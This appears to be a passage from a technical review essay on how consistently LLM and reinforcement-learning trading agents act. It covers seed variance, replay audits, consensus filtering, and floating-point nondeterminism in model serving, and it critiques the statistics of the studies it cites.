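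The bitcoin experiment can't separate these causes because it varied only the run and the temperature. To test the effect of memory, a tester would give the model its position and recent trades in some runs and withhold them in others. To test the effect of forced choices, the model would choose between three actions in some runs, and in others it would name the percentage of the account to hold in bitcoin. Zhang and colleagues also claim that instructions such as a minimum holding period don't fully stop rapid reversals, but the reported experiment doesn't compare runs with and without such instructions. Trading was also free, so fees didn't discourage quick reversals.

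### Writing the strategy once

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose taking the model out of the daily decision. The model reads a request for a strategy and writes a short Python program. Ordinary software then runs the program on past prices to determine whether to own the asset or hold cash each day. The same program run on the same prices always makes the same trades.

The test used 903 requests. Of these, 633 came from sources such as brokers' research reports, trading platforms and academic papers. A language model wrote the other 270 at three levels of difficulty. The easiest requests contain a complete rule, such as buying when an indicator falls below 30. The middle level leaves out some of the numbers, and the hardest includes only a goal, such as steady returns with limited losses.

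Six models wrote five programs for each request, and did so at both temperatures for the 270 graded requests, for a total of 35,190 programs. The backtests covered two cryptocurrencies and five American stocks from 2021 through 2025, with a cost of 0.1% per trade.

Average Sharpe ratios hardly depended on temperature. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest difference across models and difficulty levels was below 0.008, but their results for individual levels include differences of almost 0.03. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed Gemini 3 Pro's ratio from 0.604 to 0.632 at the middle level and from 0.734 to 0.705 at the hardest, and these changes nearly cancel in the overall average. Both changes are small, but the best and worst models at the easiest level were also only 0.029 apart.

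Two programs written for the same request can have similar average results without trading alike, because one could profit from rising prices and the other from rebounds after a fall. Zhang and colleagues also found that results typically varied about a tenth as much between programs for one request as between requests. That is encouraging, but different requests describe different strategies and should produce different results. The finding also isn't directly comparable with the bitcoin test, which covered one asset for one year, because these results are averages over seven assets and five years.

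The writing of the program is still random, so a developer who submits the same request again may get a different program. Language models are also inconsistent when they do research. In the repeated tests from *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times for 45% of the series with no pattern, but for only 15% of those with a weak pattern.

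When a model writes a program that then does the trading, a single unlucky draw can affect every later trade. Suppose a model asked for a bitcoin strategy writes a trend-following program half the time and a program that buys after price falls the other half. Each program makes the same trades whenever it is run on the same data, but two customers who made the same request could hold opposite positions for much of a year. When a model makes a new decision each day, the effects of luck partly average out.

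On the other hand, a developer can read a program, test it on other years and reject it before risking any money, which is not possible with the replies a model will give next month. This seems a stronger argument for the remedy than repeatability alone.

The programs also give more reason to doubt that missing memory is a cause. Zhang and colleagues say that code preserves its internal state over time, but their rules for writing requests forbid any strategy that tracks its own position. The resulting programs repeat their trades exactly without tracking their holdings. They can still be sensitive to perturbation wherever they use a threshold. A program restricted to prices, volumes and indicators can't react to news.

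### Models that repeat themselves

Language models can be very consistent in other economic decisions. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet two classic tasks from experimental economics. Each model played the role of 40 participants whose age, gender and field of study came from real people.

In the auction task, a participant sold one item in each of 60 rounds and set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, from 0 to 100. If the highest bid reached the reserve, the participant received the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. In the inventory task, a participant ordered between 0 and 300 units in each of 30 rounds before learning how many customers would buy. The selling price and the cost changed from round to round.

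Feng and colleagues ran every set-up three times, and correlations between runs exceeded 0.99 for both the participants' decisions and their profits. The main experiments used a temperature of 1.0, and results were consistent at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The models' reserve prices varied much less than those of human participants.

The auction prompt contained the full history of earlier rounds, while the inventory prompt gave only the current price and cost. Both tasks produced repeatable decisions, so a model without memory can make consistent decisions even when it samples its words at random.

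The inventory task is easier to repeat than a trade because it has a known solution. With demand equally likely to take any value from 0 to 300, the best order is

q = 300 × (p − c) / p

where p is the selling price and c the cost. At a price of $12 and a cost of $3, this gives 225 units. No such formula tells a trader whether to buy bitcoin tomorrow.

A correlation of 0.99 also allows small differences between runs. Suppose the ideal orders vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 60 units, and each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 6. The correlation between runs would be 60² / (60² + 6²) ≈ 0.99. One run might order 225 units and another 231, which makes little difference to profit. But if the model had to answer "large" or "small", with the dividing line at 228, these two runs would give opposite answers. The high correlations are therefore compatible with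 the idea that forced choices amplify small differences, but they don't confirm it, because the models and tasks also differed.

Repeatability is also weak evidence of skill. In this kind of auction, the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders, but all three models raised theirs when the number of bidders went from one to four. GPT-4o had a strategy in the sense that it repeated a rule, but the rule was bad with one bidder. It set an average reserve of about 2, and a lone bidder who accepts pays exactly the reserve. In the lower-valued of the two bid distributions, where the average bidder would pay 25, a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 per round, while the best reserve, about 42, earns 10.5.

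There is some evidence of steadiness in trading as well. In the repeated runs of *EvolveTrade*, two agents with fixed strategies on GPT-5-mini had monthly returns with a standard deviation between 0.15 and 0.66 percentage points. Each agent had only three runs, and a month gives differences less time to build up than the year in the bitcoin test. Still, these results make it unlikely that every language model that trades directly is as erratic as Gemini 3 Pro.

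### Agreement among several models

Another remedy keeps language models involved in the daily decision but uses several of them to check the evidence. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, argue that trading agents treat everything they retrieve as equally reliable, so one false or irrelevant report can change a trade. Their system has different models report separately on a company's finances, its share price, the news and public sentiment, then gives more weight to claims that appear in several of these reports.

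To do this, the system breaks each report into single claims and measures how similar they are in meaning and in any numbers they contain. It groups similar claims from different reports and scores each group:

score = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion

Support is the share of reports that contain the claim, cohesion is the average similarity within the group, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose two of three model-written reports contain the claim that a company's sales grew by 12%, and the third gives 20%. With a cohesion of 0.95 and α = 0.5, the claim of 12% scores 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. The system keeps high-scoring claims and gives the rest less weight. It also adds a record of the results of earlier trades and price trends calculated by ordinary code.

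Li and colleagues first tested the system on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia in the first quarter of 2024. Filtering by consensus raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26%, but the maximum drawdown also grew, from about 3% to 8%. The models may have learned about those months in training, so they ran a second test from 1 January to 18 February 2026, using only information available at 1 p.m. each day. The system again balanced return and risk better than single models. But this test covered only 32 trading days and the same three large technology companies, whose shares often move together, so the sample is far too small to show a lasting advantage.

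The study measures stability by "decision convergence", which is whether the agent's provisional decisions, made as it reads each kind of information, match its final decision that day. The 19 human participants, all students or faculty at Harvard, usually kept to their early judgments, while ordinary language-model traders often changed theirs at the last step. Consensus filtering and the calculated price trends made the system more consistent by this measure. But the measure does not compare repeated runs, so it cannot show whether an agent would make the same trade again. An agent could settle early on buying in one run and early on selling in the next.

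The models supply evidence rather than voting on the trade itself. A single trader model makes the final decision, so its randomness remains. A vote would greatly reduce that randomness only when the models clearly favour one action. If each of five independent models buys with probability 0.90, majority voting reduces disagreement between two runs from 18% with a single model to 1.7%. If each buys with probability 0.60, voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 43%.

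Real models are also not fully independent. They learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can also discard correct but rare evidence, especially when markets change quickly. If only one model finds an early report of a failed product, the system may discount the report just when it would be most useful to the trader.

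## The view that changed actions are acceptable when outcomes do not suffer

Barton and colleagues argue that several actions can satisfy the same strategy, so "a changed choice is not automatically a wrong one". For example, an instruction to buy coins that are gaining may fit four coins equally well, and an agent that picks a different one of the four on each run has followed it every time. On this statistical view, a tester should compare the distribution of results with and without the perturbation, and changed actions matter only if the results get worse or vary more. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat changed actions as evidence that an agent has no strategy.

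Suppose an agent chooses action a with probability p_a, and that action has an expected return of q_a after costs. If a* is the agent's most frequent choice, the cost of its variation is

cost = q_a* − Σ_a p_a q_a

An agent might choose an action with an expected return of 0.30% in 70% of runs and one with 0.10% in the rest. This variation lowers its expected return by 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 percentage points per decision, compared with always choosing the better action. If both actions have an expected return of 0.30%, the variation has no effect on expected return, although runs that choose different actions will still earn different amounts on any particular day.

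### Two fleets and a replay

Barton and colleagues work at the DX Research Group, a laboratory that built and operates both trading platforms described in their September 2026 paper. One of them, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March. Its 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins, crypto tokens that usually have no product or revenue behind them. A single model, Qwen3-235B, made a decision for each account about every five minutes. The median account kept about 49% of its value.

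The second platform, DXAP, opened in June and offers perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Most of its agents trade paper accounts of $10,000 at live prices. By mid-August they had completed 14,596 orders, 5,035 of them with real money. With fees adjusted to a common rate, the agents together lost about $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

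The replay test ran Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7 on 416 recorded situations each, drawn from seven days, at a temperature of 0.6. Barton and colleagues scored the decisions by regret, the shortfall from the best result achievable in each situation. Average regret was between 263.27 and 264.37 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for all three models, and no difference was statistically significant.

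In the part that forbade inaction, each model received the same 280 cases three times. Fable 5 changed its asset or direction in 35% of the cases, and the Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. If a case counts as changed whenever the three choices are not all the same, two runs would differ in 23% to 35% of cases for Fable 5 and in 60% to 95% for the Qwen models.

The less stable models did not make worse choices. Barton and colleagues ranked each choice against the alternatives, and the scores ranged from 0.486 to 0.508, where 0.5 is the score expected by chance. They conclude that the variation had no measurable economic cost in this replay.

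### No skill to lose

Those scores are also the main weakness of the inference. When a model picks no better than chance, replacing one of its picks with another does not worsen results on average, so the replay was very unlikely to show any harm. The replay gives no information about an agent whose first choice is usually better than its second.

Fable 5 was much steadier than the other two models, but its choices were no better. This is evidence against the idea that the instability itself destroyed the skill, though it compares only one steady model with two closely related unsteady ones.

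The lack of skill extends beyond the replay. On DXAP, agents that did well in one period were no more likely to do well in the next, with a rank correlation of 0.018. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) examined 9,101 purchases and sales of American stocks by language-model agents. Half beat a fund tracking the S&P 500 over the next five trading days. After 20 days, the stocks that the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the fund, and the stocks they had sold were 0.94% ahead. If that is typical, many of today's agents could swap purchases and sales at random without losing much. This supports the statistical view only for agents that perhaps should not be trading.

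Forbidding inaction may also have raised the number of changes. Suppose a model does nothing in 80% of runs and otherwise picks one of four trades at random. Its three choices will not all be the same in 49% of cases. If it must trade, that rises to 94%, although its relative preference for the four trades is the same. The ban can also lower the number of changes. A model that always prefers the same trade but makes it only half the time would change in 75% of cases when allowed to do nothing, and in none when forced to trade. Barton and colleagues report stability only for the forced cases, so their paper doesn't show how often the models would change if they were free to wait.

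The Qwen models, however, seem to have narrowed their options to a few trades and varied among those, rather than picking at random from every possible trade. A random pick among three equally likely trades would give a change rate of 89%, and among four, 94%. DXAP lists about 100 contracts, and an agent can bet on a rise or a fall in each, so a random pick from all of these would almost never give the same trade three times.

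### Limits of the replay

The replay could also have missed a real cost, because its 416 situations come from only seven days. If the daily difference in regret between two models had a standard deviation of 10 basis points (an invented figure), a 95% interval from seven days would be about nine basis points either side of the average. Over 100 decisions of equal size, a cost of nine basis points per decision adds up to about 9% of the amount traded in one decision.

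Barton and colleagues also winsorised the regret scores, capping extreme values before averaging. This stops a few large price moves from dominating the comparison, but it also hides part of the harm if unstable choices occasionally lead to a very large loss. Judging agents by their outcomes requires counting such losses in full. The stability measure covers only asset and direction, so two choices could count as the same even if one position was ten times larger.

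Looking at decisions in isolation also leaves out the cost of switching. An agent that changes its decision between cycles must close one position and open another. This costs 11 basis points at DXAP's latest fee of 5.5 basis points per side. On DX Terminal Pro, where each swap cost 2.3%, selling one token and buying another cost about 4.5% of the money involved. An agent with no skill can still lose a great deal to these fees.

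The laboratory also has an interest in the result because it runs most of its fleet on the Qwen 3.7 models, partly for their price. The 416 cases cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Fable 5, so a finding that unstable choices do no harm favors the cheaper option. The detailed replay report is an internal document that has not been peer reviewed. However, Barton and colleagues state that neither fleet has an edge, and they list three of their own earlier results as retracted. They seem unlikely to be hiding bad news about their agents, but an outside group should repeat the test.

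### How large the noise is

Barton and colleagues found a $3,500 spread between byte-identical prompt templates, which shows how hard it is to measure harm in money. This noise also weakens claims that a perturbation was harmless, because the comparison would probably miss a real $2,000 loss to the fleet.

Shifting the schedule by 15 minutes reversed the sign of the result in all three reported pairs, with gaps of $109, $55 and $84. The root mean square of these gaps is about $86. If pairs typically differ by that much for unrelated reasons, a tester would need about 145 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $20 between two set-ups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the noise, so the number needed could be much higher or lower.

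An agent's owner also gets the return from a single run, not the average over many. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model with different seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart. If returns are roughly normally distributed, the seed alone gives them a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. An owner might reasonably object to that much variation even if it doesn't lower the expected return.

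### The draw that lasts as long as the policy

This luck is harder to average out in reinforcement learning, because a training seed produces one policy that may trade for months, whereas a language model samples again at each decision.

Researchers outside finance noticed the problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one method ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' results differed with p = 0.0016. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) repeated their warning about seeds, observed that published studies often used five or fewer, and proposed a power analysis to choose the number.

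Studies still commonly use five seeds. In the single-author preprint *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, Djomo Goimba (2026) used five to train a PPO agent that divides an account among Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet. Training used prices from January 2018 to July 2024, and the test ran from then until March 2026. Each trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded, and the study compares the agent with four simple strategies.

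| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, seed 456 | 132.6% | 1.78 | 29.0% |
| PPO, seed 123 | 74.3% | 1.29 | 31.0% |
| PPO, seed 789 | 35.5% | 0.69 | 32.5% |
| PPO, seed 42 | 10.1% | 0.34 | 29.4% |
| PPO, seed 999 | −11.4% | −0.16 | 28.6% |
| PPO, average | 48.2% | 0.79 | 30.1% |
| Minimum variance | 52.3% | 0.91 | 19.3% |
| Momentum | 41.5% | 0.94 | 24.8% |
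| Buy and hold | 36.1% | 0.81 | 26.5% |
| Equal weight | 33.6% | 0.83 | 26.5% |

Someone who trained only with seed 456 would have reported a great success, but with only seed 999 they would have reported a loss. Concentration probably explains much of the gap. On average, the PPO accounts were as concentrated as one with three quarters of its money in a single stock, so the return depended heavily on which stock the policy had learned to weight most. Trading costs also took about 7.7% of the account each year.

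According to the study, the minimum-variance portfolio stayed close to 20% in each stock, with a largest weight of 20.2%, and the equal-weight portfolio held 20% in each. Two such similar portfolios can't plausibly return 52.3% and 33.6% over the same dates, so either the weights or the returns are probably wrong. Such an error would not affect the gap between the seeds.

### Five seeds and the average

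Djomo Goimba gives the average PPO return as 48.2% with a standard deviation of 51.0 points and an interval from −11% to 133%. That standard deviation divides by the number of seeds. Dividing by one less, as is usual for a sample, gives 56.9. The interval is simply the range from the worst seed to the best. It is not an interval for the average, which five results determine as follows:

48.2 ± 2.776 × 56.9 / √5 ≈ 48.2 ± 70.7

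The average over all possible seeds could therefore be anywhere from about −22% to 119%. The results of all four simple strategies fall well inside that range, so the study can't establish whether PPO does better or worse than any of them. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would take about 125 seeds.

Five seeds can be enough when results vary little between them. Duong and Huynh found a standard deviation of only 1.1 points across five seeds, so the same calculation puts their average return between about 25.9% and 28.7%. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* used three seeds and reported a large spread, so the average Sharpe ratio of its PPO learner could be anywhere from −6.2 to 4.7.

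*CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated safety tasks outside finance, provides a comparison from an easier setting, with agents trained on eight tasks using 20 seeds. The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On most tasks, each further seed reduced it only slightly. In Djomo Goimba's study, the margin is 147% with five seeds. According to *CRAX*, a few seeds can also understate the variance, in which case a tester may stop adding seeds too early.

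A rank test comparing two training methods with five seeds each can detect only very clear differences. *GoAnt* (2026) explains that ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252 ≈ 0.008, which requires all five results of one method to beat all five of the other. If the runs are instead paired by seed and compared with a signed-rank test, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so even five wins out of five would not be significant at the usual 5% level. *GoAnt*, which uses several search programs to find trading signals, treats the runs as unpaired because two searches with the same seed soon take different paths.

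Yerra and Allam used more seeds, so they could reach a firmer conclusion. Their 21 PPO policies returned 195.0% on average from 2019 to 2023, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 174% to 216%, below the 243.6% from buying all 30 stocks and holding them. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, about one seed in seven would beat buying and holding. A researcher who trained five policies and published only the best would have about a 53% chance of reporting that PPO beat buying and holding.

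The same 21 policies also show how unchanged outcomes can mislead. When Yerra and Allam replaced all the news scores with a neutral value at test time, the average return fell only from 195.0% to 190.9%, and the change in Sharpe ratio was not significant. These outcomes could mean that the agents were robust to losing the news, but also that they had learned little from it.

### Five seeds and the worst case

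The worst of five seeds is a poor estimate of the worst that can happen. If a sixth seed comes from the same distribution, it has a one-in-six chance of doing worse than all of the first five. A tester can also calculate how likely a group of seeds is to contain no failure at all:

P(no failure in n seeds) = (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of all seeds that lead to an unacceptable result.

| Share of seeds that fail | Chance that 5 seeds show no failure | Chance that 21 seeds show no failure |
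|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 34% |
| 10% | 59% | 11% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% |

A tester needs 59 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one result from the worst 5%. In Djomo Goimba's study, one of five seeds made a loss, which is compatible with a true rate of losing seeds from about 0.5% to 72%.

Some common summary statistics make the worst case harder to see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. It is useful for comparing the typical performance of two methods. For the five portfolio returns, it is about 40%, but it leaves out the losing seed. An owner who can use only one policy would want to know about that seed.

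Djomo Goimba's drawdowns support a firmer conclusion than the returns. All five were between 28.6% and 32.5%, worse than the published figure for every simple strategy. If half or fewer of all seeds had drawdowns that bad, the chance of seeing them in all five would be at most about 3%. So the five seeds are reasonable evidence that most policies from this training method would have had larger drawdowns than the simple strategies in this period, provided the figures for those strategies are right.

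That conclusion applies to only one period, and running more seeds can't extend it to another. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) tested models that rank stocks (without reinforcement learning) over blocks of 125 trading days. The seed determined which training examples the model saw. Within one block, the best and worst seeds of a single design differed by up to 4.39 in Sharpe ratio, while the designs differed by at most 0.60. But whether a result was positive often depended on the period. In the block covering the 2020 recovery, 51 of 55 results were negative, so twenty more seeds there would mostly have produced more losses. In the next block, 52 of 55 results were positive.

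An owner can make returns depend less on the random seed by running several policies together. In *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks*, Holzer, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained and tested three kinds of learner ten times on the 30 Dow Jones stocks, then averaged the learners' action probabilities. The combined agent's returns had about half the standard deviation of the separate agents' returns. Averaging three independent and equally variable results would reduce the standard deviation to 58% of a single result's, so the improvement is close to what simple diversification would produce.

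The owner can apply the same idea without retraining by splitting the money. Five equal accounts, one for each of Djomo Goimba's policies, would together have returned the average of 48.2%. The owner would have given up the chance of a 132.6% return but avoided the risk of putting everything into the policy that lost 11.4%.

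## The view that the same input must always produce the same action

An agent can earn good returns on average and still make a terrible trade that its owner must explain to an auditor. On the audit view, the agent should take the same action every time it gets the same input, whatever the effect on profit. The owner needs to be able to replay a decision to fully explain it or find the fault behind it.

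A trading agent might sell a large holding for no apparent reason. The cause could be a wrong price, an outdated note, a change in the instructions or an unlucky random draw. If the sale happens every time the firm's engineers rerun the stored input, they can find the cause by correcting one item at a time until the sale stops. If it happens in only one in ten reruns, they need 29 reruns without a sale after a correction to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that the correction had an effect.

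*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) mentions a real intermittent fault. In September 2025, Anthropic traced random anomalies in Claude's output to a wrongly compiled sampling program. The error affected only certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so a customer who sent the same request again could easily have missed it.

### What a replay needs

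Fixing the seed is only part of the job. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the model's reply as

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Here S is everything available to the agent, P gives the model's probabilities for the next word, D is the procedure that picks words, and R is the state of the random-number generator. The reply repeats if all of these stay the same and the hardware does the arithmetic the same way. A seed controls only R. Web pages and databases can change between the first run and the replay, so the firm must also save the full prompt and every result the agent's tools returned.

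Khatchadourian and Franco save the prompts, replies, times, model settings and document versions. They also keep retrieved passages in a fixed order, because changing the order would change the prompt.

An investigator can see from these records what the agent read and did, without rerunning it. Repeatability matters when the investigator wants to know what the agent would have done if one item had been different.

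### Repeatability and accuracy in financial agents

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested seven models on three tasks of 50 cases each. The agents had to decide how to handle suspicious-transaction alerts, proposed trades that might break portfolio limits, and errors in financial data. Each task had three possible decisions, such as approving, rejecting or modifying a trade. All 4,705 runs used temperature 0. Models on local machines ran each case eight times, and models accessed through a company's interface ran each case three times.

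In each cell below, the first figure is the share of cases in which every run reached the same decision, and the second is the share in which the most common decision was correct.

| Model | Runs per case | Alerts | Proposed trades | Data errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 100% / 38% | 100% / 20% | 94% / 42% |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 | 100% / 34% | 82% / 51% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 86% / 35% | 62% / 34% | 84% / 43% |
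| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% / 52% | 96% / 63% | 94% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% / 40% | 50% / 57% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% / 33% | 86% / 67% | 84% / 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 72% / 69% | 78% / 40% | 64% / 24% |

Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between repeatability and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31. Khatchadourian concludes that neither measure can replace the other, so a firm has to test both. An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation of 0.45 between repeatability and faithfulness to the evidence, but that figure relied on reconstructed data.

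The new result is weak evidence either way. Two of the 21 combinations cover only two cases each, and without them the published figures give a correlation of about −0.20. Khatchadourian calculates that a study would need at least 611 combinations to reliably detect a correlation as weak as −0.11.

Qwen2.5 chose "modify" for 82% of the proposed trades, although only seven of the 50 needed modifying. It was repeatable mostly because it kept giving the same answer. A program that ignored its input and dismissed every alert would be perfectly repeatable and correct in half the cases, more often than five of the seven models. One that tried to fix every data error automatically would be right 60% of the time, more often than any of the five models tested on that task.

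The different numbers of runs also distort the comparison, since eight runs have more chances to disagree than three. If each run independently departs from the usual decision 5% of the time, all three runs will match in 86% of cases, but all eight in only 66%. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-20b could therefore have been about equally steady on the proposed trades, despite scoring 86% and 62%.

Agents sometimes reached the same decision through different tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same decision in every run for 72% of alerts, but made identical tool calls in every run for only 44%. For at least three of the 50 alerts, gpt-oss-20b made the same calls in every run and still reached different decisions, so a log of an agent's tool calls isn't enough to reproduce its decision.

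A firm that checks 1,000 independent decisions and finds 75% correct knows the agent's accuracy to within about 2.7 percentage points, whether or not the agent would repeat each decision. So Khatchadourian seems to go too far in arguing that accuracy figures aren't trustworthy for compliance until an agent is highly repeatable. But the firm still can't promise an examiner that any particular decision will come out the same way again. Even if each decision has a 95% chance of matching on replay, the chance that 20 selected decisions all match is 36%.

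### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

Even at temperature 0, where the model doesn't choose words at random, rounding can change the reply. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. In this format the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up when the computer then adds 1:

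(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1

In the second order, each small number is too small to change the 1, so both disappear.

A model adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch. The graphics chip divides the sums among its cores, and it may divide them differently when the batch is larger or smaller. A different type or number of chips can also change the order.

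Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel calculations on the chip, a common explanation that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* corrects. The laboratory multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results matched bit for bit even though the cores were working in parallel. But the result for one row changed when the chip processed 2,047 other rows with it. The server would therefore give the same replies to exactly the same set of requests, but a customer can't control what everyone else sends.

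These differences usually don't matter, because the most probable word has a clear lead. But when two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model's next word was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run on the same question, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

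Each new word a model writes depends on all the words before it, so once one word differs, the rest of the text can differ too. A trading agent that begins "I know the trend is weak" may reach a different decision from one that begins "I have a profit to protect". Models that reason at length before answering have many more chances to reach a near-tie between possible next words.

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations. This is equivalent to fewer than three problems, because the contest has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one percentage point. The length of the contest answers varied much more, with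 a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens (words or parts of words).

With 32-bit numbers, accuracy on the contest didn't vary. The format keeps 16 more binary digits than bfloat16, so rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller and flip far fewer near-ties.

### How a rounding error grows or disappears

A model converts each piece of the prompt into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through dozens of layers of calculation. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, shifted these numbers very slightly in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and measured the change at the end of the last layer. If f is the model's calculation, x the original list and v the direction of a shift of size ε, the growth is

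D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

They found three kinds of behavior, depending on the size of the shift:

- The smallest shifts vanished in rounding, and the output stayed identical bit for bit. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the limit was around 10⁻¹⁰.
- Slightly larger shifts changed some rounding results in the early layers, and later layers amplified the difference. The growth then had little to do with the direction of the original shift.
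- With shifts as large as 0.1, rounding hardly mattered, and the output responded to the actual change in the input.

When Islam and colleagues increased the shift in tiny steps, most steps didn't change the output, so the median growth was zero. A few steps caused jumps, and the average growth ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. These averages are large partly because the formula divides by the size of the step. The largest total change in the output was only about 0.015.

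Such a change matters mainly when the two leading next words have nearly equal scores. Islam and colleagues adjusted the numbers for the French prompt to produce such a near-tie, then tested a grid of points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The winning word differed in 15% to 16% of neighbouring pairs, and the grid broke up into roughly 780 to 870 separate patches. If a coin toss had decided the word at each point, half of the pairs would have differed.

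The measurements show how an error far too small to see can change a word. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers constructed the tie, and the leading word is normally well ahead. A shift of 10⁻¹⁰ is also far too small to represent a price change, because changing "$100.00" to "$100.01" replaces a piece of text and all its associated numbers.

Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding explains many failures in systems where several models work together, but they tested no such system. They also call the rapid growth chaos. Under the strict definition that needs a long-run growth rate, and a single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers. (Jones measured such a rate by feeding a model's output back into it.)

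Repeating part of the analysis in bfloat16 and in 64-bit numbers moved the boundaries between the three kinds of behavior but didn't remove them. This is compatible with the near-perfect 32-bit results of Yuan and colleagues, because higher precision makes a flip rarer but not impossible.

### What deterministic serving achieves

Deterministic serving makes the server add numbers in the same order for each request, whatever else it is processing. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the three kinds of calculation that involve long sums. A large model at temperature 0 had given 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests, and after the change it gave the same reply every time. The method is somewhat slower because the chip can't always divide the work in the quickest way. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that companies use to run models has begun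 to adopt it.

Its effect is clearest for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Khatchadourian and Franco tested this model and four others, each on a hosted service or a local machine. The models answered questions about banks' annual reports, summarised information for clients and wrote database queries. Each task was run 16 times at each of two temperatures. At temperature 0, the two smallest models gave identical text in all 16 runs of every task. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate of identical output was 12.5%, or two runs in 16. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that this instability comes from the architecture of very large models, and advised regulated firms to use small ones.

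The traders in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* used the same 120-billion-parameter model with deterministic serving, and their replies matched in over 99.8% of repeated calls. The prompts were different too, but the architecture was the same, so it must allow stable replies. The way the hosted service ran the model is a more likely cause of the variation than the architecture.

A small model can also lose its repeatability advantage on a hosted service. Khatchadourian's 2026 study put IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite in the most repeatable group when it ran on a local machine, but in the 50% to 90% group on IBM's cloud. Two IBM employees wrote the earlier study, and IBM has a commercial interest in recommending small models such as Granite.

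A rate of 99.8% still leaves room for surprises over a year. An agent that makes five calls on each of 250 trading days makes 1,250 calls. With a 0.2% chance of a different reply on each,

expected differences = 1,250 × 0.002 = 2.5

P(no difference) = 0.998^1,250 ≈ 8%

The second figure assumes that the calls are independent. Differences may cluster, for example on days when the model is nearly undecided, which would raise the chance of a year with no differences. A different reply may also lead to the same trade. But the 99.8% covers only identical prompts. If a changed reply alters the notes or arguments that a later call reads, that call's prompt is different and the figure doesn't cover it.

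Deterministic serving also has to last as long as the audit records. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds only while the model, its serving software and the type of chip stay the same. A firm that must replay a trade years later would need to preserve all three. It can't do so with a closed model that another company runs and may withdraw. Khatchadourian reports that Anthropic's interface did not accept a seed.

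### Repeatable but still sensitive

Perfect repeatability doesn't make an agent robust to small changes in its input. A program could hash its prompt, then buy if the hash is even and sell if it is odd. It would pass every replay test, but its trades would have no sensible basis, and a price change of one tick would reverse them about half the time.

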